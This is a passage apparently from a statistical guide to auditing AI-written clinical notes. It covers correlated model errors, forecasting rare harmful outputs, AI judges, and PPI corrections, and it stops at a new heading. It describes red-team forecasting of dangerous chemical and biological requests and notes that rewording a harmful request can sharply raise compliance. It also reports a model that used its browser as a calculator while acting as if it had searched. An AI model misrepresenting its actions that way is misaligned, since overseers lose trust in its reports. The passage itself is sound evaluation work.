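*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises the more general objection that agreement can look excessive if the baseline doesn't account for how hard each question is. Nikhil Garg also worked on the leaderboard study.

Suppose two coding tools each decide whether 100 charts support a diagnosis. Both tools always get the 80 clear charts right. The other 20 are ambiguous, and each tool gets half of them wrong, independently of the other, so each has an overall error rate of 10 percent. If errors were independent across all 100 charts, the tools would both be wrong on about one chart (10 percent of 10 percent), but they are both wrong on about five. Their errors have a correlation of 0.44 across all the charts, even though they are independent on the ambiguous ones.

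To allow for difficulty, Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the ability θ of each model and the easiness d of each item from the pattern of right and wrong answers:

chance that model j is right on item i = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Φ converts the result into a probability, and the parameter a measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. They counted every answer option as a separate item, so the baseline also allows for especially tempting wrong options. They then measured how much more the models agreed than the formula predicted. On the same leaderboards, the remaining correlations were far smaller than with the earlier baselines, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

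This doesn't prove that the models err independently, because the formula estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. If all the models share a weakness, the formula will count the questions it affects as hard. When the researchers included only OpenAI's models, the excess correlation almost disappeared, and it grew again as they added other companies' models. They also showed mathematically that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

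On Hugging Face, question difficulty does not explain some of the models' shared behavior. The models form two clusters that match their developer and model family, and that have little to do with overall accuracy or the subjects they are good at. For HELM, Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the models are similar or the questions are hard. They recommend choosing a baseline on theoretical grounds and checking whether the conclusion holds with other reasonable baselines.

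The objection matters less to an auditor than it first seems, because in the example with 100 charts both tools miss about five errors whether the cause is an ambiguous chart or shared training data. The cause matters when the hospital tries to reduce that number. A different model might correct an error that two models learned from the same data, but it can't recover words that the microphone never picked up.

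### A second model as the checker

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how many false claims two models will both accept. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, then

share accepted by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose a coding tool reviews 10,000 charts of patients without anemia and wrongly adds the diagnosis to 10 percent of them. A second model reviewing the same charts would wrongly accept the diagnosis in 5 percent.

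| Relationship between the errors | False diagnoses that pass both models |
|---|---|
| Independent | 50 |
| Correlation of 0.25 | About 210 |
| The checker's errors are all among the tool's | 500 |

The tool makes 1,000 mistakes in every row. A hospital that assumed independence would expect the checker to catch 95 percent of them, but with complete overlap the checker would catch only half.

The middle row uses the average correlation that Gorbett and colleagues measured between models' written answers. They tested 15 openly available models on true and false claims from five datasets. After they adjusted for the models' tendency to answer yes, an average of 13.3 percent of the false claims passed both models in a pair. If the models' errors had been independent, the figure would have been 9.3 percent. Correlation added the other 4 points, so using more accurate models would have helped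 more than using less similar ones. Correlation accounts for a larger share of the shared errors when the models are more accurate. In the anemia example, it accounts for about three-quarters of the false diagnoses that pass both models.

Pairing models from different families made little difference. In tests that read the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, mixing families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method of reading the activity, that share rose slightly.

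On three of the datasets, between 8 and 37 percent of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. A hospital can expect lower figures, because half the claims in these tests were false by design. If 1 percent of the statements in its notes are false, and two models both accept 13 percent of those and all the true ones, about 0.13 percent of the statements they both accept will be false.

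Some shared errors show up without human review. An auditor can ask two models whether the doctor examined the patient's heart and, separately, whether the doctor did not. A model that answers yes to both questions must be wrong about one of them, and if both models do this, they share an error. But if both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers look like correct ones. Gorbett and colleagues prove that agreement data alone can't distinguish these shared errors from correct answers. A hospital that uses two models therefore still needs people to check a random sample of the notes that both accepted.

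Using one model's answers as the standard for another also distorts the measured error rate. Suppose a coding tool is right on 70 of 100 charts and the model judging it is right on 80, including 65 of the tool's 70 correct charts and 15 of its 30 incorrect ones. If the two give the same wrong code on 9 of the 15 charts they both get wrong, the judge will approve 74 of the tool's codes (65 + 9), so the tool's measured accuracy will be 74% instead of 70%. Kim and colleagues found on Helm that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

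Adding models has a limited effect when they share mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but which one could not be identified from the vote.

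Choosing models for diversity helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares groups of models chosen this way with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave 0.2 to 4.3 fewer wrong majority answers per 100 questions on each of the ten benchmarks. On a test of graduate-level science, 7.3 percent of their majority answers were wrong, compared with 9.3 percent for the other groups.

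### Why separate models can share a blind spot

Models may fail together because none of them learned about a rare case. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, analyze this mathematically for models trained on the same data. Suppose one recording in 10,000 mentions a particular drug, and several scribes learn from the same random set of 10,000 recordings. The chance that the set never mentions the drug is 37 percent. Every scribe may then get it wrong, however many there are. Reducing the chance to 1 percent would take about 46,000 recordings.

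Training the same kind of model again helps only if its mistakes come from randomness in the training process. A hospital can't tell whether its model's mistakes do, because vendors seldom publish their training data.

Scribes' errors may overlap much less than exam answers do. Fox and colleagues' results imply a correlation of only about 0.08 between errors in notes on the same consultation. That figure combines errors of all kinds and applies to scribes rather than the models that check them.

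*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models as checkers on pairs of clinical notes, one with an error and one without. The models often found the relevant passage but gave both notes the same verdict. Two checkers that both lean toward approval would share many misses even if they were trained on different data. The study does not show how often a checker would miss an error made by a particular scribe, which is the figure a hospital needs.

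### Forecasting failures from near misses

A language model asked for dangerous instructions 10,000 times might refuse 9,999 times and comply once. A single test query would probably get a refusal. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each query's probability of producing the bad output, then use the highest of these probabilities in a small test to forecast what will happen when users send far more queries.

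They first convert each probability to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities, so that one in a million and one in a thousand are clearly different. They then rank the queries and keep the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score is roughly one that a single query in 1,000 would reach, and the tenth highest is one that a query in 100 would reach. They fit a straight line to these ten points:

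ln(share of queries above the score) ≈ a × score + b

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. To forecast the score that one query in n will exceed, they set the share to 1/n and solve:

forecast score = −(ln n + b) / a

Finally, they convert the score back to a probability. In the hypothetical example below, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries and the others come from extending the line.

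| How rare the query is | Its probability of a bad output |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% (forecast) |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.4% (forecast) |

If the tester had asked for only one answer to each of the 1,000 queries, the test would almost certainly have shown no failures. The tester could then have used the rule of three to set an upper limit on the failure rate, but could not have found that a few queries were much riskier than the rest.

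The same line can also be used to forecast the share of queries whose probability of a bad output exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one bad output in the whole deployment. That chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities for each query. It can be high even if no single query is especially risky. For example, it is 63 percent for 100,000 queries that each have a one in 100,000 chance of failing.

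### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, used 100 to 1,000 of them as the test, and forecast results for larger sets. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

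| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among the deployment queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one bad output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time. If the 1.7 figure describes the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by a factor of several thousand on average. The method underestimated the highest probability 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake for a hospital, because they make a product look safer than it is.

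In most of these tests, the "bad output" was one specific sentence or keyword, because a computer can calculate its probability directly, although a model can give the same dangerous advice in many other words. In a smaller test, the researchers generated at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a keyword. These forecasts were closer, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the researchers included only substances for which the risk was still moderate in the test.

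The method assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the measured scores and that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues support the first assumption with extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in big samples behave, but the theory allows other tail shapes. They met the second by drawing the test and deployment queries from the same pool. Their deployments were at most about a thousand times as large as the tests.

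### When the line is too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real user prompts labeled toxic in the chat dataset WildChat. The bad output was a reply that began with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

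They divide the forecast's error into three parts. The first is random noise in the highest test scores, which tends to make the forecast too high under the usual calculation. The second arises when the true tail curves above or below the line. The third arises when the test misses a rare, risky kind of query, which always makes the forecast too low. In one of their experiments, a risky kind made up 0.32 percent of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts had an 87 percent chance of including none, while a deployment of 891 had a 94 percent chance of including at least one.

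Visits with an interpreter could cause the same problem in a hospital. If they make up 0.2 percent of visits, a random test of 300 recordings has a 55 percent chance of including none. The auditor could not tell from the other visits' scores how badly the scribe handles interpreters, even with a better curve, and would again need a separate sample.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its highest risks follow the line more closely. This reduced the squared forecast error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about three. A vendor could try this training, but a hospital usually can't retrain its AI scribe.

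Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made the first step of the method cheaper and more realistic. They use importance sampling: they alter a copy of the model to make harmful answers common, then give each harmful answer x a weight to correct for the alteration:

weight = probability of x in the original model / probability of x in the altered model

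Adding up the weights of the harmful answers and dividing by the total number of answers gives the original model's failure rate. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling. It counts any answer that an AI judge labels harmful, whatever its wording. It requires access to the model's internal parameters, which customers of a commercial scribe rarely have.

Their results also show that rewording a query can greatly change its probability. For one harmful request, an innocent-looking rewording raised the probability from about one in a million to 19 percent. If scribes are as sensitive to phrasing, a recording that gives a sound note in every trial is weak evidence that the scribe will write a sound note for another patient who describes the same symptom differently.

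Angell and colleagues report accurate worst-case forecasts for unseen queries, but these forecasts were easier to make than that suggests. They randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests into a test set (30 percent) and a deployment set (70 percent). If they assigned each rewording separately, as their description suggests, nearly every request appeared in both sets. The deployment set was also only a little over twice as large as the test set.

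### Whether past queries resemble future ones

OpenAI has tested the second assumption on real traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used an AI grader to measure the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the model's release, they compared these rates with those in actual use. Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

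That figure partly reflects that some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others. For the newest model, GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same. They were more useful when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, correctly predicting the direction 84 percent of the time.

The largest forecasting error was for a fault in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the test software and the live product. Changes in what users asked would have put a forecast off by a factor of at most about 2.5.

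A hospital could use this approach before accepting a new version of its scribe. It would run October's recordings through the new version and have reviewers check a random sample of the notes. The test would be most informative if it used the same templates, microphone settings and links to patient records as the clinic. It would still miss very rare faults. Williams and colleagues point out that a million simulated conversations would probably not include a failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing one is about 10 percent.

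Another method reaches rarer failures by giving up realistic queries. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts, keep those that produce the worst behavior, and generate similar ones from them. If they keep the worst tenth three times and a fifth of the final prompts cause the failure, its estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. They needed as few as 200 trials to estimate how often models produced extremely long or repetitive answers. But a computer generated the prompts from another model's vocabulary, and the researchers warn that these probabilities don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

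### What a near miss would look like in a clinic

None of the tail experiments used recordings of patient visits or insurance claims. To apply the method of Jones and colleagues to a scribe, an auditor could have it draft 100 notes from each of 300 recordings and count how often each recording produces an invented finding. A person or an AI would then have to check all 30,000 drafts. If an AI checked them and shared the scribe's mistakes, the measured probabilities would already be too low when the auditor fitted a line to them.

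The method also needs faults that occur with varying probability. A scribe that sometimes mishears a drug name would give the auditor a range of scores. A broken template that adds a heart examination every time would give probabilities of zero or one, and an ordinary random sample would find it more easily. If a software bug copies another patient's allergy into the note only when two doctors open their charts at the same moment, replaying the recordings one at a time would never trigger it. Every score for that fault would be at the minimum, so the auditor would have nothing to extrapolate from.

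## Experiments on using model scores and AI judges to save human reviews

Having an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's output, read a million notes costs far less than having people read 3,000. Researchers have tested three ways to get more out of a fixed number of human reviews. The first is to divide the notes into groups by the model's stated confidence before sampling them. The second is to have a judge grade every note and use the human reviews to correct for the judge's mistakes. The third is to combine the judge's grades and the human grades in a single estimate. How many reviews each method saves depends heavily on how common the faults are.

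### Grouping records by confidence

Suppose the scribe in the October example also gives each of the 8,000 notes a confidence score. The compliance officer can do 200 reviews and has to decide how to divide them among three groups.

| Confidence | Notes | True fault rate | Reviews if proportional | Reviews if equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7,000 | 4% | 175 | 67 |
| Medium | 800 | 15% | 20 | 67 |
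| Low | 200 | 40% | 5 | 66 |

Either way, the officer weights each group by its size, as in any stratified sample:

estimate = sum over groups of (group's share of all notes) × (fault rate in the group's sample)

Both designs give 6 percent on average. The standard error is about 1.6 percentage points with proportional allocation and 2.1 with equal allocation, compared with 1.7 for a simple random sample. Equal allocation is less precise because it uses two-thirds of the reviews on an eighth of the notes.

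The ratings can be useful even if they are inaccurate, as long as notes with lower ratings contain more faults. For example, a scribe's ratings can still help if it reports 99 percent confidence in notes that are right 96 percent of the time. If the ratings don't predict faults at all, proportional allocation gives about the same precision as a simple random sample.

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro (text) and MMMU-Pro (text and images). Each model gave an answer and a probability, from 1 to 100 percent, that the answer was right. Most models were overconfident. On MMMU-Pro, the gap between average confidence and accuracy was 10 percentage points for the best-calibrated model and nearly 60 for the worst.

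They then simulated 5,000 audits for each design, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had answered 80.54 percent of 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions correctly. Each audit revealed only some of the right answers. With 200 reviews, the root-mean-square error was 2.46 percentage points with proportional allocation and 4.56 with equal allocation.

A simple random sample of 200 would have had an error of about 2.8 points. Proportional allocation therefore made 200 reviews as precise as a simple random sample of about 250, while equal allocation made them only as precise as one of about 75. An ideal allocation, based on knowing how much the answers in each group varied, would have reduced the error only to 2.41 points, so a hospital would have had little to gain from estimating that variation with a small pilot sample.

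Choi and colleagues also give a guarantee that holds for any pattern of errors, but it is very loose. For 200 reviews with proportional allocation, it ensures only that the estimate will be off by 5 points or more in at most 74 percent of audits. The actual figure should be around 4 percent, given the typical error of 2.46 points. To guarantee an error below 0.1 points in 95 percent of audits, the same formula would require 1.8 million reviews.

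### Correcting for an imperfect checker

Suppose a share θ of all records is faulty. A checker flags a share s of the faulty records and, by mistake, a share α of the sound ones. The total share it flags, q, is

q = sθ + α(1 − θ)

Subtracting α from both sides gives q − α = (s − α)θ, so

θ = (q − α) / (s − α)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The auditor calculates q from the checker's verdicts on all the records, and estimates s and α from a sample that people have also reviewed.

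Suppose 1,000 of a million notes are faulty, and a checker catches 90 percent of faults but also flags 1 percent of sound notes.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty notes | 900 | 100 |
| Sound notes | 9,990 | 989,010 |

The checker flags 10,890 notes, or about 1.09 percent, and about 8 percent of those flags are correct. A hospital that treated the flag rate as the fault rate would overestimate the number of faults by a factor of about 11. The correction recovers the true rate: (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001.

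But the hospital has to estimate α. If reviewers check 1,000 sound notes and find that the checker wrongly flagged 10, the corrected fault rate is 0.1 percent. With 9 false alarms it would be 0.21 percent, and with 11 it would be slightly below zero. The corrected rate would be negative in about 42 percent of such audits.

Corrected rates can fall below zero in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether products and films that AI systems recommended were in a catalog. For one film catalog, it had only three labeled examples of titles outside the catalog, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative estimates with zero. That avoids an impossible number, but a hospital could easily misread the zero as evidence that its notes contain no faults.

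No formula can recover the defect rate from the output of a checker that never flags anything, so an auditor should test a checker on known faults before relying on it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. In 100 conversations, its automatic quality gate reported no failures, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the AI judge noted a suspected bug in 125. However, the company had never connected the judge's scores to the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

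### Human reviewers make the same two mistakes

The same arithmetic applies if the checker is a person. Suppose human reviewers catch 90 percent of faults and wrongly flag 1 percent of sound notes. In a random sample of 3,000 notes, 3 of them faulty, they would report about 33 faults, and the hospital would estimate a fault rate of 1.1 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Missed faults lower the estimate, but when faults are rare, false alarms can easily raise it by more.

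A second reviewer could reread the 33 flagged notes in a few hours. If the second reviewer also flags 1 percent of sound notes, but for reasons unrelated to the first reviewer's, almost no false alarms would remain. But reviewers who apply the same mistaken rule would confirm each other's errors, and rereading only the flagged notes would not find faults in the notes that weren't flagged.

Human mistakes also affect the correction for an AI judge's errors. Choi and colleagues point out that if reviewers are sometimes wrong, the sample measures how often the judge agrees with them rather than how often it is right. If nobody knows the reviewers' error rates, one human verdict per record isn't enough to determine the true fault rate.

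### Why an accurate judge can waste reviews

A judge that approved every October note would be 94 percent accurate but useless for an audit. The correction divides by the gap between s and α, so a small gap magnifies every error in the estimates.

Suppose an AI judge grades all 8,000 October notes and flags 800. In the officer's sample of 200, it flags 10 of the 12 faulty notes and 14 of the 188 sound ones, so it is right about 92 percent of the sample. The corrected fault rate is

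(0.10 − 14/188) / (10/12 − 14/188) ≈ 3.4 percent

One more false alarm in the sample would have reduced the corrected estimate to 2.7 percent. Its standard error is about 2.5 points, larger than the 1.7 points the officer gets by counting the 12 faults and ignoring the judge. The correction uses the 200 human reviews only to measure the judge's mistakes and discards their direct evidence about the fault rate.

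Choi and colleagues express this as an efficiency ratio, the number of human reviews needed without a judge divided by the number needed with one:

ratio = θ(1 − θ)(s − α)² / [θ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ)√(α(1 − α))]²

A ratio above 1 means the judge saves reviews. The October judge's ratio is about 0.45, so the officer would need around 450 reviews with the correction to match 200 without it.

Each of eight models judged the other seven, which gave 56 pairs on each set of questions. On MMLU-Pro, only 6 of the 56 pairs had a ratio above 1, and on MMMU-Pro none did. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84 percent of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but its ratio was 0.25, so using it would have quadrupled the human work. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, with 89 percent accuracy and a ratio of 1.45. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 accepted 84 percent of correct answers but also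 40 percent of wrong ones.

Even these ratios are optimistic, because they are based on free, unlimited AI verdicts and on an auditor who can choose how many correct and incorrect answers to use for measuring the judge's errors. In a real audit, nobody knows which records are faulty until someone reviews them. The auditor can't take the faulty examples only from the records the judge flagged, because the judge would then appear to catch every fault.

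At October 2026 API prices, the six successful pairs would have saved money only if a human review cost more than $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 or $21.55, depending on the pair. A five-minute review at $60 an hour costs $5, so five of the six pairs would have saved money at that rate. Grading a full clinical note against a transcript would cost more than grading one multiple-choice answer, so a hospital's thresholds would probably be higher.

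Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, reached a similar result with different data. They compared seven judges with people's votes on which of two chatbot answers was better, and none would have improved on using human reviews alone. On an easier set of comparisons, a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, did. A judge's efficiency therefore has to be measured on the task it will perform.

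### When the judge's error rates change

Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the fault rate changes, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. Under that condition, an auditor could measure s and α once and reuse them every month.

That condition can fail when the vendor changes the scribe, even if the judge stays the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the same judge grade two models' answers to biology questions. The gap between s and α was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Applying one model's error rates to both could make the better model look worse and give a confidence interval that excluded the true difference between them.

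The danger is greater with rare faults. In the example with a million notes, suppose a new version of the scribe uses unfamiliar wording, which raises the judge's false-alarm rate from 1 to 2 percent while the true fault rate stays at 0.1 percent. A hospital that kept using the judge's old error rates would calculate a fault rate of 1.2 percent and conclude that the update had made faults twelve times as common.

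### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), introduced in 2023, uses the human sample to measure the judge's average error directly, without separating misses from false alarms:

estimate = judge's flag rate in all records + (human fault rate in the sample − judge's flag rate in the sample)

In October, the judge flagged 10 percent of all the notes and 12 percent of the sample, and people found faults in 6 percent of the sample. The estimated fault rate for all the notes is 10 + (6 − 12), or 4 percent.

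A later version, PPI++, starts from the human result and gives the judge only as much weight as its verdicts deserve:

estimate = human fault rate in the sample + λ × (judge's flag rate in all records − judge's flag rate in the sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. It is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts, with a small adjustment for sample size. Here λ is about 0.4. The sample happened to contain a higher share of suspicious notes than the whole frame, so the officer lowers the 6 percent estimate to 5.2 percent.

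| Method | Estimated fault rate | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviews alone | 6.0% | 1.7 |
| Correction for the judge's error rates | 3.4% | 2.5 |
| PPI | 4.0% | 2.0 |
| PPI++ | 5.2% | 1.4 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. They also proved that, under their assumptions, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method can be for yes-or-no verdicts. In the example, plain PPI is still worse than human reviews alone because the judge made more mistakes in the sample (16) than there were faults (12).

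The precision of PPI++ depends on ρ², the squared correlation between human and AI verdicts. With n human reviews and N records in total, the reviews are worth

n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

ordinary reviews. The October judge has a ρ² of 0.31, so the officer's 200 reviews are worth about 286. The officer must choose the 200 notes at random. If the officer samples whole clinicians instead, the calculation has to use each clinician's average, as *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains for clustered designs.

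### Tests with few human reviews

PPI++ never does worse than human reviews alone in very large samples, but auditors most want help when they have few reviews. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much error estimating λ from a small sample adds. For measurements that follow a bell curve, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between human and AI grades exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is about 0.19 for n = 30 human reviews and 0.07 for n = 200.

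Using the same reviews to choose λ and to calculate the estimate also makes confidence intervals too narrow. In a test on protein-structure data, where the correlation was 0.81, 95 percent intervals from 20 labels contained the true value only 87 percent of the time. Splitting the sample in two and using each half to choose λ for the other brought coverage close to that of human labels alone, but widened the intervals.

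Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested a version of PPI++ that adjusts λ for small samples. In about 3.7 million simulated comparisons between groups with no real difference, its false positive rate was close to the intended 5 percent. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each product or version in a comparison, and refuses to report results from fewer than 15. With a judge whose ρ² was 0.4, each human label was worth about 1.6 labels without the judge, on average. Arawjo considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 too poor to be worth using.

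The simulations also show why a hospital should correct its judge's scores even when the judge agrees well with people. On rating scales, uncorrected scores were most likely to produce a false difference when agreement was between 0.8 and 0.9 on common measures, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". For yes-or-no verdicts, one judge with an agreement (kappa) of 0.81 led to false positives about 37 percent of the time. A judge can agree with people on most notes and still favor one product's longer answers, and a large sample makes that small bias look statistically significant.

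Arawjo also warns against adjusting the judge's instructions on the same notes that the auditor will use for the correction. The judge would then do better on those notes than on the rest, and the correction would be too small.

### How many people should review

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the same relationship into a way to plan an audit. In the first stage, a judge grades all N records. In the second, people review a random n of them. If the auditor would have needed n* reviews without a judge, the number needed with one is

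n = N(1 − ρ²) / (N/n* − ρ²)

Suppose we want the precision of 200 ordinary reviews and ρ² is 0.7. If the judge grades 2,000 records, people need to review only 65. Each additional AI grade helps less, because the number of human reviews, n, can't fall below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here. The October judge, with a ρ² of 0.31, would reduce the 200 reviews to about 139.

The estimate stays unbiased even if the judge is poor, because the auditor controls each record's chance of human review, but it can be less precise than planned. If a pilot study suggested a ρ² of 0.7 but the true value was 0.4, the 65 reviews would give the precision of about 106 reviews without the judge, instead of 200. Kim recommends planning with a cautiously low ρ².

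An auditor can also assign more human reviews to the kinds of record that the judge grades badly. In one of Kim's examples, ρ² is 0.8 for half of 1,000 records and 0.3 for the other half. The best plan uses 94 reviews, with 33 in the first half and 61 in the second. An auditor who ignored the difference would need about 101, so the saving is modest. A bad split, with 150 in the first half and 45 in the second, takes 195 reviews to reach at least the same precision.

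### What changes when faults are rare

Most of these experiments had far higher error rates than a hospital would tolerate in its records. GPT-5.5 got about 19 percent of the MMLU-Pro questions wrong, and every model got more than 36 percent of the MMMU-Pro questions wrong. The next table uses the checker that catches 90 percent of faults and flags 1 percent of sound notes, and varies only the fault rate. The last three columns show how many human reviews are needed to match the precision of 1,000 human reviews without an AI judge, if AI verdicts are free and unlimited.

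| Faulty notes | Flags that are right | Correction for error rates | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 205 | 174 | 170 |
| 6% | 85% | 330 | 273 | 248 |
| 1% | 48% | 1,365 | 1,093 | 577 |
| 0.1% | 8% | 12,600 | 10,000 | 927 |

At a fault rate of 20 percent, this checker would save about 80 percent of the reviews with any of the methods. At a fault rate of 0.1 percent, PPI++ would save 7 percent of them, and the other two methods would need at least ten times as many reviews as an audit without AI. By the formula from Lee and colleagues, a judge that is equally accurate on faulty and sound records must be right about 85 percent of the time to save reviews when half the records are faulty. When faults are rare, the judge must be wrong less often than the scribe, so if one record in 1,000 is faulty, it must be right about 99.9 percent of the time.

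A small sample can also miss the checker's errors. If 0.1 percent of notes are faulty, this checker has a 74 percent chance of agreeing perfectly with a perfect reviewer on a random sample of 30, nearly always because both approve every note. When they do, plain PPI would make no correction and report the checker's raw flag rate, 1.09 percent. PPI++ would give the checker no weight and report zero, with a standard error of zero. Arawjo's minimum of 30 labels is therefore far too low here. An auditor who wanted 30 faulty notes in the sample would need about 30,000 reviews.

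The checker is much more useful for deciding which notes people should read. Reviewers would find one fault in every 12 flagged notes, compared with one in 1,000 notes chosen at random. Pinterest, the image-sharing site, uses risk scores in a similar way when measuring how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily random sample in which items with higher risk scores or more views are more likely to be chosen. Every item has some chance of selection, and the estimate weights each sampled item by one divided by that chance. Using risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy.

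Sampling has to favor high-scoring items only moderately. In a simulation where 0.5 percent of items had violations, selecting items in proportion to their risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46 percent. Selecting them in proportion to the fourth power of the score made the interval nearly three times as wide as the one from proportional selection, because a few low-scoring items then had very large weights.

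Pinterest has an AI model label the sampled items and people check a random subset, so false alarms still matter. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 percent of views are violations, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent makes about half the detections wrong. They apply the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured violation rate.

A hospital could have people review a random sample of the notes the checker flagged and another of the notes it didn't. With 3,000 reviews of the million notes, the most precise split would be about 700 flagged notes and 2,300 others. Reviewers would expect to find 57 or 58 faults among the 700 flagged notes, compared with 3 in a simple random sample of 3,000. The hospital would estimate that the flagged notes include roughly 900 faulty ones in all, give or take 220.

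The sample of 2,300 unflagged notes would probably contain no faults. By the rule of three, almost 1,300 of the 989,110 notes that the checker passed could still be faulty, although the true number is 100. The hospital would have a much better lower limit for the total number of faulty notes, but its upper limit would be above 2,000. A simple random sample with three faults gives an upper limit of about 2,600, so the checker does little to rule out faults it can't detect.

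## A worked audit design for a million AI-written notes

Suppose a health system's clinicians sign a million AI-drafted notes a month, and the system can pay for 3,000 human reviews. It keeps every recording until reviewers have finished, so the million notes are both the universe and the sampling frame. All the numbers in this design are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic.

| Part | Reviews | Source of the notes | Purpose |
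|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 1,500 | All million notes | Estimate the overall fault rate and find unexpected faults |
| Post-change sample | 600 | The first 50,000 notes after a new model or template | Catch a bad update early |
| High-risk sample | 600 | 50,000 other notes with warning signs | Find more of the dangerous faults |
| Planted errors | 300 | Copies of notes with an error added | Measure how many faults reviewers miss |

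If all 1,500 notes in the random sample are clean, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 2,000 faulty notes in the million. The auditor samples notes individually rather than by clinician, so no design effect inflates the variance.

The high-risk notes might be those that add an allergy, describe a physical examination during a telephone visit, or have a flag from an AI judge. Every note in this group has the same known chance of selection.

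### The first 50,000 notes after a change

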